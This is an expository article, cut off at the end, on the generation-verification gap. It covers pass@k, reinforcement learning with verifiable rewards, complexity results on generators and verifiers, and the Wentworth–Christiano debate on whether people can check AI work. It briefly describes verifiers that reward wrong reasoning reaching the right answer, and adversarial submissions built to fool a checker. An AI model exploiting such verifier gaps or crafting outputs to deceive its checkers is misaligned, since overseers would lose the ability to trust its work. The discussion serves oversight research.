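# The generation-verification gap and whether reward can elicit outputs a model cannot produce

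## Producing an answer, checking an answer, and what "cannot produce" means

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how hard it is to produce a correct answer to a problem and how hard it is to check a proposed one. For many problems, checking is easier. This matters for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts, because a developer who can recognise a good answer can train the model without writing one. Some researchers hold that this training mainly makes a language model more reliable at things it could already do, while others hold that it can lead the model to answers it could not previously produce. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what "could not produce" means.

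### A small sudoku, solved and checked

A small sudoku has four rows, four columns and four 2 × 2 boxes. The solver must fill the blanks so that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 4 once. The puzzle on the left below has twelve blank cells, and the grid on the right is its only solution.

```
1 .  . .        1 2  3 4
. .  . 2        3 4  1 2

. .  4 .        2 1  4 3
. 3  . .        4 3  2 1
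```

One way to solve it is to visit each blank cell and rule out the digits already in its row, column or box. Each cell shares these with seven other cells, so a first pass over the twelve blanks takes 84 looks. That pass fills four cells. For example, the third cell of the top row cannot be 1, 2 or 4, so it must be 3. A second pass over the remaining eight cells takes 56 looks and fills them all, for a total of 140. Checking the finished grid takes 52 looks, 48 to read twelve groups of four cells and four to compare the printed digits with the original.

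The difference is modest because the puzzle is easy. A solver who filled the blanks blindly and checked each result would face 4¹² possible fillings, about 16.8 million. Hard puzzles on the usual 9 × 9 grid lie between these extremes, because the solver gets stuck using elimination and has to try a digit, follow its consequences and go back if they lead to a contradiction. Checking a completed 9 × 9 grid always means checking 27 groups of nine cells, however hard the puzzle was to solve.

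Checking saves work because the checker does not have to repeat the search. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), a short essay, gives the example of a differential equation, where a candidate solution can be checked by substituting it into the equation, however it was found. The essay also notes that a finished grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but proving that a puzzle has none is usually harder, because a solver who finds nothing may not have searched enough. For some problems, though, a solver can produce a certificate that no solution exists. P versus NP is the open question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. It concerns how the work grows with the size of the problem, so a single puzzle is not evidence either way.

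### Two uses of one phrase

For a prompt x (here, the unfinished grid), the correct set S(x) contains every correct output. The sudoku's correct set has one member, while the correct set for "write a function that sorts a list" is infinite because programmers can write the same function in endless ways. A generator is any procedure, possibly random, that takes a prompt and returns an output. A verifier takes a prompt and a proposed output, and accepts or rejects that output.

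The outputs that a verifier accepts form its accepted set A(x), which may differ from S(x). Suppose a sudoku checker tests the rows and columns but not the boxes. It accepts the true solution to the puzzle above, but also the incorrect grid with rows 1423, 4132, 3241 and 2314.

"Generation-verification gap" has two meanings. The first is the difference in difficulty between producing an answer and checking one, as in the sudoku. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) uses the term this way, with a language model as the generator and a reward model (a second network trained to score outputs) as the verifier. The paper hypothesizes that for many practical tasks, the rule for scoring an output is simpler than the rule for writing a good one, and so easier to learn from the same data.

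In the second use, the gap is a number that researchers measure. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the average quality of a model's outputs after a verifier has filtered or reweighted them, minus the average quality before. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 answers right, and its verifier keeps 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. That leaves 36 right and 18 wrong answers, so accuracy rises from 40% to 67% and the gap is 27 percentage points. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a close variant, in which the verifier picks one answer from several candidates and the gap is positive if the pick is right more often than a single attempt.

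The two uses do not always agree. Checking a sudoku is easy for a careful reader, but a model that checks carelessly may gain nothing from filtering its own grids. A small measured gap also doesn't show that checking is hard. Song and colleagues point out that a generator that is already right 99% of the time leaves room for a gap of at most one percentage point, and that one that always gives the same answer leaves the verifier nothing to choose between.

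### How a language model produces an output

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the score of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With only three tokens and scores of 5, 3 and 0, the probabilities come to about 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. Sampling means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process with the longer text. The computation of the probabilities is deterministic, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain, and the chance enters with the draw. This is why the same prompt can yield a right answer on one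 try and a wrong one on the next.

The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If a model fills in the twelve blanks of the sudoku one digit at a time and gives the right digit a probability of 0.9 at every step, the whole solution has a probability of about 0.28. At 0.5 per step, it is 1 in 4,096.

The model's coverage of a prompt is the total probability of all the outputs in S(x), which is the chance that a single sample is correct. Coverage is usually more useful than the probability of one particular text, which can mislead. A 200-token answer in which every token had a probability of 0.8 has an overall probability of about 4 in 10²⁰, but the model that wrote it may still answer the question correctly nearly every time, in different words.

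### What a reward adds

In pre-training, developers adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine how probable each output is) to raise the probability of existing text, most of it written by people. Reinforcement learning starts from the resulting model. The model samples outputs for a prompt, a verifier scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This process doesn't require anyone to supply a complete example answer.

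When the verifier is a program, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Learning to Correct* (2026) describes a typical setup, in which an external verifier returns yes or no for each attempt and the reward is 1 or 0. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a program that compares the model's final answer with a stored one when a mathematics question has a known answer, and runs unit tests (small programs that call the new code and inspect what comes back) when the task is code. A long written proof fits this scheme less well because it has no short answer to match.

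The reward depends on which outputs the verifier accepts, even if those differ from the ones the developer wanted. For example, a program that compares only final answers gives full reward to a wrong argument that reaches the right number. The verifier also scores only the outputs the model samples during training, so a correct answer that is never sampled earns no reward, even if the verifier would have scored it highly.

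### Counting several attempts with pass@k

A model's outputs vary from sample to sample, so one attempt per problem is a poor guide to what it can produce. Researchers usually measure pass@k instead, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used it to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing Python. They wrote 164 programming problems by hand, with an average of 7.7 unit tests each, and counted a sample as correct if it passed the tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

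The paper prints three of the problems along with the chance that a single sample from the model passes: 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. If samples are independent and each passes with probability p, at least one of k passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which gives these values:

| Chance that one sample passes | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
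| 0.17 | 17% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |

In practice p has to be estimated, and putting the estimate into the formula gives results that are too low on average. Chen and colleagues therefore drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the number c that passed, and computed 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the 200 would all be failures. For a problem with two passes in 200, this method estimates pass@100 at 0.75, while putting the estimated p of 0.01 into the formula gives 0.63.

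A high pass@k assumes that someone can find the good sample among the bad ones. A version of Codex further trained on correct standalone functions solved 37.7% of problems with one sample and 77.5% when unit tests picked the winner out of 100. Picking the sample with the highest average log-probability per token under the model instead gave 44.5%. Most of the gain from extra samples was therefore available only to a user with a good verifier.

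### Four senses of "cannot produce"

Someone who claims that a model cannot produce an output y might mean any of the following:

1. No setting of the model's weights could compute it.
2. Its probability is exactly zero.
3. Its probability is too small for any affordable number of samples.
4. The model has the ability but does not show it under the prompts in use.

Whether any setting of the weights could produce an answer depends on the model's architecture. Today's language models are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, show that under standard conjectures a transformer that answers at once cannot decide, for graphs of every size, whether a path leads from one point to another, even with ideal weights. An idealised transformer that first writes out enough intermediate steps (a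 number polynomial in the length of the input) can solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer solves in polynomial time. Even if suitable weights exist, training may not find them. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) makes this point and cites a proof by Kraus and colleagues about problems that transformers cannot solve without written reasoning. In one formal model of learning, transformers that do use written reasoning cannot reliably extend what they learn about these problems to longer inputs. All of these results concern rules that must work at every input size. They rule out almost nothing for one prompt and one finite answer, since some setting of the weights could store that answer.

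Language models rarely give an output a probability of exactly zero, even when we would ordinarily say they "cannot" produce it. The exponential function is never zero, so the softmax gives every token some probability, as *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) notes. Every finite string of tokens therefore has some probability too. One exception is sparsemax, an alternative to the softmax described in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026), which can assign a true zero. Sampling rules that remove unlikely tokens before the draw are a far more common source of zeros. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens (this k is unrelated to the one in pass@k), and top-p or nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) gives formal definitions of both. In the three-token example above,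 top-p sampling with p = 0.95, the setting Chen and colleagues used in their Codex evaluations, keeps the first two tokens and drops the third. An answer that needs the third token there can never appear, although the model gives that token a probability of 0.6%.

With ordinary sampling, the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) gives every output a nonzero probability, so it is trivially true that reinforcement learning never produces an output the base model gave zero probability. The debate over reward training is about the other two senses of "cannot produce".

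Whether a success probability p is too small depends on how many samples a user can generate and check. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, the user needs roughly 3/p samples. That is about 600 for the hardest of the three Codex problems, which is a manageable number, and about 50 million for a model that guesses blindly at the twelve blanks of the small sudoku. Fifty million is still feasible if a program checks each grid in microseconds, but not if a person has to read each one. What counts as out of reach therefore depends partly on how much work checking takes. The same arithmetic applies during training, where the number of samples per prompt is limited and the model receives a reward only if one of them succeeds.

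The remaining sense, in which a model has an ability but does not show it, depends on what it means to have an ability. Chen and colleagues offer a definition in an appendix on alignment. They call a model "capable" of a task if it has the "(possibly latent) capacity" to perform it, and they list sufficient conditions. One is that the model can be made to perform the task by prompt engineering, fine-tuning on far less data than pre-training used, direct surgery on the model or a similar technique, provided that the technique draws on latent capabilities rather than adding new ones. Another is that the model is capable of a second task that it could not do without being able to do the first.

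Researchers gave Codex 158 of their programming problems, preceding each with three correctly solved examples in some runs and three subtly buggy ones in others. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the difference grew with the size of the model. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The researchers concluded that the model was capable of better code than it was writing. A low success rate under one prompt is therefore weak evidence about the model as a whole, because the same weights may be much more likely to produce a correct answer under another prompt.

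The definition has "various problems and subtleties", according to a footnote in the paper. It does not specify how much fine-tuning still counts as light. More seriously, it counts only techniques that bring out latent abilities, and whether reward training does this is disputed. Someone who already regards reinforcement learning as elicitation can credit the base model with everything the trained model does, while someone who regards it as teaching can refuse to, and the definition cannot settle their disagreement. Asking what it took to raise the probability of a correct answer is more informative. If rewording the prompt was enough, the model already had the ability, but calling the ability "latent" explains very little if it took a long training run on problems that the base model had failed in thousands of attempts.

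## Efficient generators and efficient verifiers in complexity theory

Complexity theory compares problems by how fast the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the length n of the prompt. An algorithm is efficient, or runs in polynomial time, if its number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. At n = 100, an algorithm with n² steps takes 10,000 steps, while one with 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰.

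### Relations, P and NP

A search problem is a relation R between prompts and outputs, with R(x, y) = 1 if y is in the correct set S(x) and 0 otherwise. Theorists call R an NP relation if an efficient algorithm, called the verifier, can compute R(x, y) and the length of every correct output is at most polynomial in n. The length condition matters because an output of exponential length would take exponential time to write down.

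Every NP relation defines the yes/no problem of whether an input x has a correct output. NP is the class of these problems. A correct output is a witness for the answer "yes", since anyone can run the verifier on it. P is the class of yes/no problems that an efficient algorithm can decide without a witness, and every problem in P is also in NP.

A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. The Indian Institute of Science's lecture slides *Computational Complexity Theory* describe the NP-complete problems as the hardest in NP, because if any one of them is in P, then all of NP is. The standard example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true.

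### What counts as an efficient generator

*Uniform Generation of NP-witnesses using an NP-oracle* (Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank, 1998) defines a generator for an NP relation as an algorithm, possibly random, that takes a solvable x and returns either a member of S(x) or a failure symbol. It must fail with probability below some constant less than 1. Elsewhere in the theory, the requirements are weaker or stronger. The generators in this table all run in polynomial time but differ in how often they succeed and on which prompts.

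| Generator | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Weak | On every solvable x, the output is correct with probability at least 1/q(n), for some polynomial q |
| Strong | On every solvable x, the output is correct with probability at least 2/3 |
| Average-case | For an x drawn from a given distribution of solvable prompts, the output is correct with probability at least 2/3, counting the randomness in both the prompt and the generator |
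| Almost uniform | The generator is strong and, when it succeeds, returns every member of S(x) with nearly the same probability |

An average-case generator may fail every time on some prompts if those prompts are rare enough, so it may not be a strong generator, or even a weak one. A strong generator meets the average-case requirement for any distribution of prompts.

### Turning a weak generator into a strong one

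An efficient verifier closes the distance between weak and strong generators. The procedure runs the weak generator k times with fresh randomness, checks each output and returns the first one that the verifier accepts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, which is at most e^(−pk). Taking

k = ln(1/δ) / p

therefore brings the chance of failure down to δ or less. The rule of 3/p samples for a 95% chance of success is this formula with δ = 0.05. A strong generator needs δ = 1/3, which takes about 1.1/p attempts. If p is at least 1/n³, that is 1.1n³ attempts, which is still a polynomial number. If p is 2⁻ⁿ, the number of attempts is exponential and the method is useless for large n.

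A program can find a large prime by guessing numbers at random and testing each one, because efficient algorithms can test whether a number is prime. Roughly one in every 693 numbers with 1,000 binary digits is prime, so the program has a 99% chance of finding one within about 3,200 guesses. For numbers with n binary digits, the chance per guess is about 1/(0.69n), so adding the test turns a weak generator into a strong one. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm that produces an n-digit prime without random choices, and repeated runs of the guessing method return different primes. *Polynomial-Time Pseudodeterministic Construction of Primes* (Santhanam and colleagues, 2023) gives an efficient random algorithm that, for infinitely many values of n, returns the same n-digit prime on nearly every run. The result covers any efficiently checkable property that a large enough share of strings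 have.

Repetition helps an average-case generator less. Suppose one generator always solves half of the prompts and never solves the rest, while another solves each prompt half of the time. Both have an average success rate of 50%. With ten attempts and a verifier, the second reaches 99.9%, while the first stays at 50%. As with pass@k, repetition helps only if a verifier can pick out the correct output.

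### From yes/no answers to solutions

P = NP holds exactly when every NP relation has an efficient deterministic generator that succeeds on every solvable prompt. Such generators imply P = NP because we can decide whether x has a solution by running the generator on x and checking its output with the verifier. The verifier accepts exactly when x has a solution, since the generator would have found one if it existed. With a strong random generator, the same test never wrongly answers yes and misses a true yes at most a third of the time. If every NP relation had one, NP would be contained in random polynomial time, a slightly weaker result than P = NP.

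The other direction is more useful, because it turns a procedure that only answers yes or no into one that finds solutions. Take the formula

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃)

and a subroutine that decides whether a formula has a solution, without giving the solution. Four queries are enough to find one:

| Values fixed so far | What remains to satisfy | Answer | Consequence |
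|---|---|---|---|
| None | The whole formula | Yes | Continue |
| x₁ true | x₃ and (not x₂ or not x₃) | Yes | Keep x₁ true |
| x₁ true, x₂ true | x₃ and not x₃ | No | Make x₂ false |
| x₁ true, x₂ false, x₃ true | Nothing | Yes | Keep x₃ true |

A formula with n variables takes n + 1 queries, whereas blind search may try up to 2ⁿ assignments. If P = NP, an efficient algorithm can answer each query, so the whole procedure is efficient too. This method, called a search-to-decision reduction, works for any NP relation if each query tests whether a given beginning of an output can be extended to a correct one, because that question is also in NP.

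Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, apply the idea to text, where the task is to produce any string that meets a constraint and has a nonzero probability under a language model. They prove that this task can be NP-hard even when a finished string is easy to check. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, in which the solver must choose which of D given weights add up to a target, and checking a choice takes only addition. They then add a process verifier, which decides whether an unfinished string can still become a correct one. If this verifier is perfect, trying each token in turn at each position solves the task, and the number of queries is at most D times the vocabulary size.

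In the simplest example, a model writes D random binary digits, and the only correct output is all zeros. Sampling whole strings and checking each one takes an average of 2ᴰ × D token draws. Checking each token as it is drawn, and redrawing it if the verifier rejects it, takes an average of 2D. For D = 20, the first method takes about 21 million draws and the second takes 40.

This saving assumes that a process verifier is available. For the knapsack problem, a perfect process verifier has to decide whether the remaining weights can make up the remaining sum. That problem is NP-complete, so the verifier now has to do the hard computation instead of the generator. The definition of NP guarantees an efficient verifier only for complete answers, which does not imply that there is an efficient way to check partial ones.

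### Where yes/no answers are not enough

Some search problems always have a solution, so asking whether one exists does not help to find it. For example, every whole number above 1 has a prime factorisation. To find a factor of a composite number N, a solver can instead ask whether N has a factor between 2 and k. The smallest factor above 1 is at most √N, so the solver can search up to that limit, choosing k to halve the remaining range each time. For N = 2,021,027, about 11 answers lead to the factor 1,009.

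The full factorisation is a witness for either answer to this new question, since it shows whether there is a factor in the range. Problems whose "no" answers have efficiently checkable witnesses form the class coNP, so the factoring question lies in both NP and coNP. It could be NP-complete only if NP = coNP, which most theorists doubt. An efficient algorithm for factoring would therefore probably not yield one for SAT, and a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that factoring is hard.

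The same yes/no problem can arise from many NP relations, each with its own kind of witness, and one kind might be easier to find than another. *The Complexity of Decision versus Search* (Bellare and Goldwasser, 1994) constructs a problem in NP for which no kind of witness can be found efficiently, even with a perfect subroutine for the yes/no question. The proof assumes that access to witnesses enlarges the set of problems solvable in doubly exponential time. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, and the paper leaves open whether P ≠ NP would be enough. The problem cannot be NP-complete, because search always reduces to decision for NP-complete problems.

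Since that problem is artificial, Bellare and Goldwasser also suggest a natural candidate, deciding whether a number is a square modulo N. For example, 23 is a square modulo 77, because 10² = 100 leaves a remainder of 23 on division by 77. A procedure for finding these square roots could be used to factor N. To factor 77, someone could square 45, which gives 23 modulo 77 too, and run the procedure on 23. If it returns 10, the difference 45 − 10 = 35 shares the factor 7 with 77. If it returns 45 or −45, the attempt fails and they try another number. When Bellare and Goldwasser wrote, it was not known whether a yes/no subroutine for squares would also be enough to factor N.

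### Sampling the correct set evenly

The three-variable formula above has two solutions, the one the queries found and its opposite (false, true, false). The query procedure always returns the first, while an almost uniform generator would return each about half the time. *Random generation of combinatorial structures from a uniform distribution* (Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani, 1986) introduced this requirement, which can be much harder to meet than finding a single solution.

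Finding a cycle in a network of one-way streets is easy, but an efficient way to sample cycles almost uniformly would give an efficient random algorithm for every problem in NP. A cycle is a route that returns to its start without repeating a junction, and a standard search will find one if it exists. Suppose we replace each street with a chain of m forks, each of which splits into two parallel lanes that join again. A cycle of L streets then becomes 2^(mL) cycles, because there are two choices at each fork. If m is large enough (n² will do for a network of n junctions), the cycles that visit every original junction vastly outnumber all the others, provided that any exist. An almost uniform sample would then almost certainly be one of them, and deciding whether a network has such a cycle is NP-complete.

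Given a subroutine that answers NP questions, however, even exact uniformity is possible. Jerrum and colleagues had needed a more powerful subroutine for this, and Bellare and colleagues showed how to do without it. If x has at most 2n² solutions, their procedure lists them all and picks one at random. Otherwise it does the following:

1. It uses a random hash function (a rule that assigns strings to cells) to divide the solutions into cells of fewer than 2n² each.
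2. It picks a cell at random and uses the subroutine to list the solutions in it.
3. It draws a number from 1 to 2n² and returns the solution at that place in the list, or reports failure if the list is too short.

The procedure is equally likely to output any solution, because it picks both the cell and the place in the list uniformly at random. Most runs use a hash function whose cells all hold at least n²/2 solutions, so the procedure succeeds more than a fifth of the time, and repeating it raises the success probability as close to 1 as needed. If P = NP, the subroutine is an efficient algorithm, so every NP relation has a uniform generator as well as a strong one.

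Checking token by token does not sample correct outputs evenly. Botta and colleagues consider strings of D random binary digits that must contain at least one zero. With D = 3, there are seven correct strings, so an even sample would give each a probability of 1/7. The token-by-token method gives 110 a probability of 1/4 and the other six 1/8 each, because it intervenes only when the first two digits are 11, forcing the last to be 0. They note that uneven sampling often doesn't matter, since a user who wants a proof or a working program needs only one.

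### Levin's universal search

An efficient verifier always provides a generator of a kind, even if nobody knows how to solve the problem. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search procedure that is within a constant factor of the fastest possible program for finding solutions. It runs all programs at once and gives shorter ones more time. The programs are strings of bits in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another. The search proceeds in rounds, i = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

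1. In round i, run every program of length ℓ ≤ i on the prompt x, each for 2^(i−ℓ) steps.
2. When a program returns an output, run the verifier on it, counting the check towards that program's steps.
3. If the verifier accepts, return the output and stop. If no program succeeds, begin round i + 1.

A program of ℓ bits receives a share of 2^(−ℓ) of the 2ⁱ steps in round i. Because no program is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most 1, so the round takes at most 2ⁱ steps. Suppose that some program of ℓ bits finds and checks a solution in t steps. It has enough time to finish once 2^(i−ℓ) reaches t, which happens by round ℓ + log₂ t, rounded up. Adding up all the rounds until then gives a total of at most

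4 × 2^ℓ × t

steps, apart from the overhead of switching between programs. The factor 2^ℓ does not depend on the prompt, so universal search runs in polynomial time on solvable prompts if any program does. If P = NP, then universal search is already an efficient generator for SAT, and a programmer could write it down today without knowing the algorithm it would find. On an unsolvable prompt it never stops.

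In practice, the constant factor of 2^ℓ makes universal search useless. If the best program is 1,000 bits long, or 125 characters at 8 bits each, the factor is more than 10³⁰¹. Universal search uses only a program's length to decide how much time to give it. A language model that gives correct outputs a probability of p needs about 1/p samples to produce one, so 1/p plays much the same role as 2^ℓ. Pre-training helps because it can make p far larger than the share of time that universal search would give to a good program.

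### Worst-case and average-case hardness

NP-hardness is about the hardest prompts of each size. If P ≠ NP, every efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some prompts, but this result does not identify those prompts, and they may be rare or strange. NP-hardness does not apply to a single fixed prompt, because a program could store its answer. Sudoku on grids of unlimited size is NP-complete, but the small puzzle in the previous section took only 140 looks.

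Many typical instances of NP-hard problems are easy. One example is the knapsack problem, which Botta and colleagues used in their hardness proof. *On Generating Solved Instances of Computational Problems* (Abadi, Allender and colleagues, 1990) reports that an algorithm by Lagarias and Odlyzko solves almost every instance in which the weights are drawn at random from a large enough range and the target is the sum of a random selection of them. For random SAT formulas, difficulty depends on how the formulas are drawn. Iwama, in *co-NP 集合の NP 集合による近似について* (on approximating coNP sets by NP sets), mentions research finding that hard formulas cluster where a random formula has about a 50% chance of being satisfiable.

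A claim about typical difficulty must therefore specify both a problem and a distribution of prompts. Levin developed a theory of such pairs. Abadi and colleagues report that Levin and Ramarathnam Venkatesan found a pair that is this theory's analogue of an NP-complete problem. An algorithm that solved this problem in polynomial time on average over its distribution would yield similar algorithms for a wide class of NP search problems with computable distributions. Nobody has shown that P ≠ NP implies that any such pair is hard on average.

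A hardness proof therefore limits what training a language model can achieve on a family of tasks as a whole. If P ≠ NP, training with even a perfectly accurate reward cannot make a polynomial-time model solve every SAT formula without random sampling. The proof leaves open how well the model can do on the formulas users give it, and whether it will solve a particular one.

### Making a problem together with its answer

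A teacher can create a factoring exercise by multiplying the primes 1,009 and 2,003 to get 2,021,027, and so knows the answer without factoring anything. A student who divides by each prime in turn needs 169 divisions to find 1,009. For primes with hundreds of digits, multiplication is still quick, but no known algorithm for conventional computers can recover the factors in a reasonable time.

One-way functions make this difference precise. A function g is one-way if an efficient algorithm can compute g(w) from w, but every efficient algorithm given only g(w), for a random w, almost always fails to find any input that g maps to the same value. Someone who chooses w first and computes x = g(w) has both a prompt and its solution, while someone given only x has to find a solution. The definition requires hardness on random inputs, which NP-hardness alone does not guarantee.

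Abadi and colleagues study programs that take a length n and produce a pair (x, w), where x is a prompt of length n and w is a witness for it. They call such a program invulnerable if, for every efficient adversary that receives only x, there are infinitely many lengths at which its probability of failing to find a witness is at least some fixed constant. Invulnerable programs exist exactly when one-way functions exist in a correspondingly weak sense. A one-way function gives such a program in the way just described. Conversely, the function that maps an invulnerable program's coin tosses to x must be hard to invert, because anyone who recovered suitable coin tosses could rerun the program and obtain a witness.

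A problem built around a known answer is not necessarily hard. Abadi and colleagues describe a natural method for generating SAT formulas with three variables per clause. It picks a secret assignment, then repeatedly chooses three variables and adds a random clause on them that the assignment satisfies. Each variable can appear plainly or with "not", so there are eight possible clauses, and the secret assignment satisfies seven. If a variable is secretly true, it appears plainly in four of the seven and with "not" in three. With enough clauses, an adversary can recover the secret assignment by counting which form of each variable is more common. Balancing the two forms prevents this attack, but counting pairs of variables breaks the balanced version once there are more clauses.

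Abadi and colleagues also prove that if any problem in NP has an invulnerable generator, then SAT has one. They show how to strengthen a weakly invulnerable generator by running known attacks on its output and discarding whatever they solve. It is unknown whether P ≠ NP is enough to guarantee that invulnerable generators exist. Abadi and colleagues construct an artificial setting where all programs can consult the same external source of answers, P ≠ NP, and no invulnerable generators exist. A proof that P ≠ NP implies one-way functions would therefore have to use a method that fails in that setting, which rules out many of the standard ones.

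Laura Sanchis and Mark Fulk studied the simpler task of producing members of a set without witnesses. A generator for a set L takes a length n and returns members of L of that length, and it generates the whole set if every member has some chance of appearing. Any set that has an efficient generator of this kind is in NP, because the coin tosses that lead to x are a witness that x is in the set. According to Iwama's summary, Sanchis and Fulk found that most familiar sets in P and NP appear to have efficient generators, but deciding whether all of them do would settle major open questions.

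The set of unsatisfiable formulas has no efficient generator unless NP = coNP. Iwama instead generates part of the set by starting from an obvious contradiction and applying the steps of a proof in reverse, which gives a less obvious formula that is still unsatisfiable. If a proof may duplicate a clause at most polynomially many times, the resulting set has an efficient generator and is NP-complete, so its members are easy to produce but hard to recognise in the worst case.

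Producing a member of a set becomes harder as the request becomes more specific. Sanchis (1993), in *Constructing Language Instances Based on Partial Information*, asks when an efficient program can produce a member of a set that starts with a given prefix. If the prefix can be long enough, some sets in NP have no such program unless P = NP. A long prefix can contain an entire prompt and leave only the solution to fill in, so the program must solve a problem that someone else has set.

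## When producing a correct answer is easier than checking one

NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so results about NP can't show that checking is easier in general. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, raises this objection in a post titled *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thinks the common intuition that checking is easier comes from focusing on problems like equations and passwords, where checking is easy. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops running.

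Writing a program that halts is trivial, because a single line that prints "hello" will do. Checking whether a program halts is impossible in general, because no algorithm can give the correct answer for every program. Suppose a checker H could. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, loops forever if H returns "halts", and stops if H returns "runs forever". H would therefore be wrong about D whichever answer it returned.

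The producer needs only one halting program and can choose the simplest, while the checker has to handle any program that anyone submits. One commenter on the post objects that "generate" has also changed its meaning, because a sudoku solver has to solve a puzzle that someone else set, whereas someone writing a halting program can produce any program that halts. Another points out that the simplest halting programs are easy to check too, since a program with no loops or recursive calls always halts.

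### Wentworth and Christiano on delegation

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued in a comment replying to Wentworth that people who delegate work to AI systems don't have to judge every possible submission. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches high will struggle to judge one of 6.0000001 inches, but can ask for a taller pile. Someone who asks for a halting program and receives one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic can ask for one that more clearly halts. Such a delegator's accepted set A(x) is much smaller than the correct set S(x), but this does no harm as long as the producer can find an output in A(x).

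Christiano also argued that flaws are easier to confirm than to find. It is hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, because an attacker could have hidden one anywhere in the code. Once someone points to a possible hole, checking it is usually easy, so one AI system could look for flaws in another's work. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, makes the same case in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He expects people to miss subtle bugs in a large code base written by a model, but to find it much easier to judge whether a bug reported by a second model is real.

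Wentworth answered that asking for another attempt works only if the delegator can tell that a case is unclear. An adversary will look for submissions that seem clear but are wrong, so the checker must also establish that no possible submission would fool them. He added that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. If missing an error carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a problem.

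Christiano then asked for an example of a software vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out. Wentworth replied that a lack of known examples is very weak evidence, because people would rarely notice such flaws even if they were common. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm. He had looked at entries to a contest for C programs that hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out. He also noted that anyone who doubts a claimed vulnerability can watch the attack succeed. This is a good answer for software, but many other claims have no comparable test.

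Both men accept that some submissions are too hard to check. They disagree about how often a careful delegator will confidently accept a bad one, and whether a critic would expose the flaw in time. Another commenter describes a delegator who keeps repairing the flaws that an AI critic finds until the critic finds no more. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because the delegator still has to trust the critic's final report that nothing is wrong. A flaw proves that the work is bad, but there may be no comparable proof that it is good. Similarly, a satisfying assignment proves that a formula can be satisfied, but there may be no proof as easy to check that a formula has no such assignment.

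In a later essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth calls ease of verification the main difference between his views on AI and Christiano's. He argues that most of the goods in his house, from his keyboard to his refrigerator, have flaws he would have paid to avoid, and that manufacturers have little reason to fix them because buyers don't notice them. A commenter replied that Wentworth was comparing the work of making a simple thing with the work of checking all possible things, whereas Christiano compares making and checking things of similar complexity. This reply fairly defends the claim that checking is easier than making, but it doesn't show that checking is easy enough, since a buyer can inspect a refrigerator with far less effort than it takes to build one and still miss an important flaw.

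### Semiprimes

Another commenter on Wentworth's first post offers semiprimes, which are products of two primes, as a better example than halting. A program can make a large semiprime by guessing and testing numbers until it finds two large primes, then multiplying them. Checking one requires deciding whether a given number has exactly two prime factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to do this without factoring the number.

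For example, 2,021,027 is a semiprime because it is the product of two primes, 1,009 × 2,003, while 1,994,789 is not, because it is the product of three, 113 × 127 × 139. Trial division quickly distinguishes numbers of this size. For 2,000-digit numbers, an efficient primality test can show that both kinds are composite, but no known efficient test can distinguish a product of two large primes from a product of three.

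Checking is hard only for someone who has just the number. If the producer also supplies the two primes, the checker can multiply them, compare the result with the number, and test each factor for primality.

### A sampler's random choices are a witness

As with the generators that Sanchis and Fulk studied, the random choices behind an output can serve as a witness for it, provided that the generator never makes a mistake. If G is such a generator and r is the string of random bits that it uses on a prompt x, its output is

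y = G(x, r)

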